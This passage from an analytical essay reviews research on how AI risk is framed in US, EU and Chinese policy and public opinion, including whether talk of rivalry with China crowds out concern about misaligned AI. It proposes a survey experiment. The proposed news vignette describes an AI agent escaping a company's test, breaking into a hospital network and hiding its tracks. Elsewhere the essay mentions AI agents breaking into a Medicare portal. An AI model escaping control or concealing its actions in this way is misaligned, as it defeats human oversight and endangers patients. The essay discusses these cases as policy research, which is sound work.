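In a better study, one group of coders would classify each text by what its writer wants people to do, and a second group, who hadn't seen those classifications, would record where the writer thinks the danger comes from. The study would also compare texts from the same institution under the same government. This design would avoid both the circular definition and the crude measure of Futerman's word counts, though it still couldn't show that the frame caused the attention.

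Official documents may also leave out arguments that people make while deciding what to put in them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, describes "AI nationalism" as one of the assumptions that participants shared. Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, agreed that something had to be done but cautioned senators against adopting China's regulations. The 25 texts, in which only one passage combined "regulation" with "adversary", may therefore understate how often people bring up China when they discuss regulation.

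### "Safety" in Brussels, Washington and Beijing

Governments that talk about risk without mentioning rivals may still mean different things by "risk". In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

They moved a window 15 terms wide along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then scored each pair by how far it exceeded chance:

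score = log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x,y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain one term, P(y) the share that contain the other, and P(x,y) the share that contain both. Suppose "safety" appears in 100 of 1,000 windows and "robustness" in 50. By chance they would share about 5 windows. If they share 20, four times as many, the score is 2 ÷ 5.64, or about 0.35. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together.

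In the European texts, the term closest to "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.517. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI much like a medical device or a machine, which needs a certificate before it goes on sale. "High risk" is a legal category in the EU, and systems in this category have to go through a set procedure. In the American texts, "safety" was closest to "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342), which Guo and Zhang interpret as an engineer's idea of safety. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.242), which they link to maintaining social order.

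An American, a European and a Chinese official could therefore all promise to manage the risks of AI while having different dangers in mind. Guo and Zhang go further and argue that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name, which makes coordination extremely difficult.

That claim seems too strong for loss of control. An AI agent that copied itself onto hospital computers would be a danger to health, a failure of engineering and a source of public disorder. Negotiators can also write a definition into an agreement without first settling what "safety" means in general.

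The American finding rests on very little text. A word that occurs once falls into 15 successive windows, and in the American texts "robustness" and "reliability" each fell into exactly 15. So each word seems to have occurred once, near "safety" and perhaps in the same sentence. The European finding is much better supported, because "health" and "safety" shared 715 windows.

Guo and Zhang also list the roughly 50 most connected terms in each set of texts. None of the three lists mentions rivals, adversaries or races, which fits the idea that risk language keeps attention on AI. But Guo and Zhang mostly chose laws and regulatory documents, which are less likely to mention rivals than a defence strategy is.

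Loss of control isn't on the lists either, although the EU's term "systemic risk" can include it. The American list contains "privacy", "discrimination" and "employment", and the Chinese one has many terms for labelling AI-generated content. A government could never mention China and still pay little attention to loss of control, because it was dealing with other AI problems.

### How Americans reacted to talk of an arms race

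Experiments can separate cause from coincidence better than word counts can, because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran an early experiment of this kind as part of a survey of 2,000 Americans. The experiment predates today's AI systems, so its results are mainly of historical interest, but its design is still instructive.

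Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The other three groups each read one additional message, which the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* reproduces in full:

- A nationalist message argued for much more investment to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
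- A message about war warned that the two countries might deploy military AI that they couldn't fully understand or control, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- A message about common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on the danger to civilization and the good that AI could do.

Participants then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the messages mostly made little difference, except that the message about war reduced agreement with military investment by 27%.

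That figure makes the difference in people's answers sound larger than it was. About 49% of the control group agreed with more military investment and 14% disagreed, compared with 46% and 20% of those who read about war. The message about common humanity had no such effect, although it contained the same warning about uncontrollable military AI. Musk's words may explain the difference, or the result may partly be chance, since the experiment compared three messages on two questions.

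The nationalist message did not increase support for military investment. This is mildly reassuring, but the control group had already read about a race with China, and both questions were about China. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who read only about dangerous AI would have thought of China on their own.

Zhang and Dafoe's participants estimated, on average, a 60% chance that a US-China arms race would affect many Americans within ten years. They gave the same average estimate for the problem of keeping AI in line with human values, and considered the two about equally important to manage (Center for the Governance of AI, *Appendix C*).

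More recent studies come close to repeating the experiment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that gave each AI expert one of four passages at random, including one from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and one on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The survey was designed to test how experts respond to different arguments for AI safety, and the passages differ in far more than their frame.

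Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries, including the United States and China, to evaluate hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, relied on public or private oversight, and worked at the national or international level. People generally preferred safety, public oversight and international collaboration. This suggests that a government could find support for shared rules, but the study did not test whether describing the danger differently would change that support.

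Polls suggest that people's answers depend on what they are asked. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters had to choose in an April 2026 poll, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Many people evidently want both safety and US leadership, but put safety first if they can't have both.

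Opinion also differs by party. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center (2026) that it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI. A message that makes some voters think of China may therefore have no effect on others.

RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were not noticeably more worried about Chinese leadership. It infers that the worry about China comes from people's general view of the rivalry, not from what they think about AI. This evidence is only a correlation, but if the inference is right, a politician who wanted to turn a discussion of AI towards China might only need to remind people of that worry, rather than persuade them that China is dangerous.

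### Whether one worry crowds out another

Critics of talk about extinction often say it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Three groups saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a danger to humanity, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

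Warnings that AI could threaten humanity's survival raised concern about that threat. Ratings of how capable AI was of causing such a catastrophe rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than to threaten humanity.

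This is good evidence that people can take on a new worry about AI without giving up an old one. By analogy, a warning about misaligned AI needn't make people less worried about China, or the reverse. But Hoes and Gilardi did not ask about rival states, and their main test relies on ratings, which allow people to rate every danger highly. Parliaments and agencies have to divide limited time and staff among problems. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open questions about institutions, including how they set agendas and distribute funding.

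*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) made 1,063 Americans choose among 18 messages in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw a given message about three times on average, always with different alternatives.

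Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is because people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to care about a danger unconnected to their own lives. They say they haven't tested these explanations directly.

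A message can come last in such a test and still be persuasive. People also said what would move them to act, which is easier than acting. The four authors work for advocacy and communications organizations and want to build public pressure for regulation, so they had a practical interest in finding a message that works. But that interest doesn't obviously favour jobs over extinction, and they also want governments to prevent catastrophe.

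None of the six themes was about a rival state, so the most relevant comparison here is missing. If people respond to concrete dangers, a politician seeking money for AI safety may find that people can picture a foreign country more easily than a misaligned machine. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did relatively well with Trump voters and the oldest participants, which slightly supports this. The break-ins of 2026 may have made misaligned AI less abstract. A patient whose government had just admitted that an AI agent got into its Medicare portal might react differently from an American in 2025.

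### An experiment on the frame alone

A direct test would keep the danger the same and change only how an official describes it. Suppose researchers write a short news story about an AI agent that escapes from a company's test, breaks into a hospital network and hides its tracks until engineers stop it. Everyone reads the same facts and the same estimate of how likely a worse incident is. Without that estimate, readers might think the danger is greater when they see threat language, which tends to sound more alarming, and respond to that difference rather than to the frame.

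The last paragraph differs between groups. In the threat version, an official calls such agents a threat to society's survival and asks for emergency powers to stop them. In the risk version, the same official blames weak tests, haste and poor supervision, and asks for permanent safety standards. A third group reads only the facts. None of these versions mentions another country.

Three more groups read the same three versions with one extra sentence about Chinese companies building similar agents. With six groups, researchers can separate the effect of the frame from the effect of mentioning a rival, which was not possible with Zhang and Dafoe's design.

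Participants first say in their own words what the main danger is and what the government should do. Coders who don't know which version a participant read record whether the answer is about the AI, the company or a foreign country. Participants then divide 100 points among policies such as inspecting American laboratories, making agents easier to shut down, agreeing on limits with China and speeding up American AI to stay ahead. Agreeing with China and racing it have to be separate options, because someone can think about a rival and still want to control AI.

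If the story names no foreign countries but readers of the threat version still mention them more often than readers of the risk version, the frame alone has shifted their attention. If the difference appears only when the story mentions Chinese companies, threat language amplifies a rivalry only after someone has brought it up. The sentence about Chinese companies might also draw as many points away from safety under risk language as under threat language. In that case, officials who wanted to keep attention on AI would gain little by choosing "risk" over "threat", and would do better to consider when they mention China.

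The experiment would be affordable. If 10% of readers of the risk version mention another country, researchers would need about 680 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. The total would be about 4,100 people, fewer than in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment. Testing whether the extra sentence has a larger effect under one frame than the other would take a larger sample. Researchers should also ask participants about China at least a week beforehand, so that they can allow for existing attitudes without reminding people of them on the day.

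Wæver thought that elites decide what counts as a security problem, so the public may not be the most important audience. Researchers should repeat the experiment with legislators' staff and civil servants, though it would be hard to recruit enough of them. Researchers should also run it in China, with the extra sentence mentioning American companies.

Even then, participants would read one story on one day, while a government's frame affects budgets and job descriptions for years. To study those longer effects, researchers could find an institution that changed its frame while the government stayed the same, and compare its publications and spending before and after. Britain's AI Security Institute, which changed its name, is one example. But one would least expect a new name to matter at an institute full of people who already cared about misalignment.
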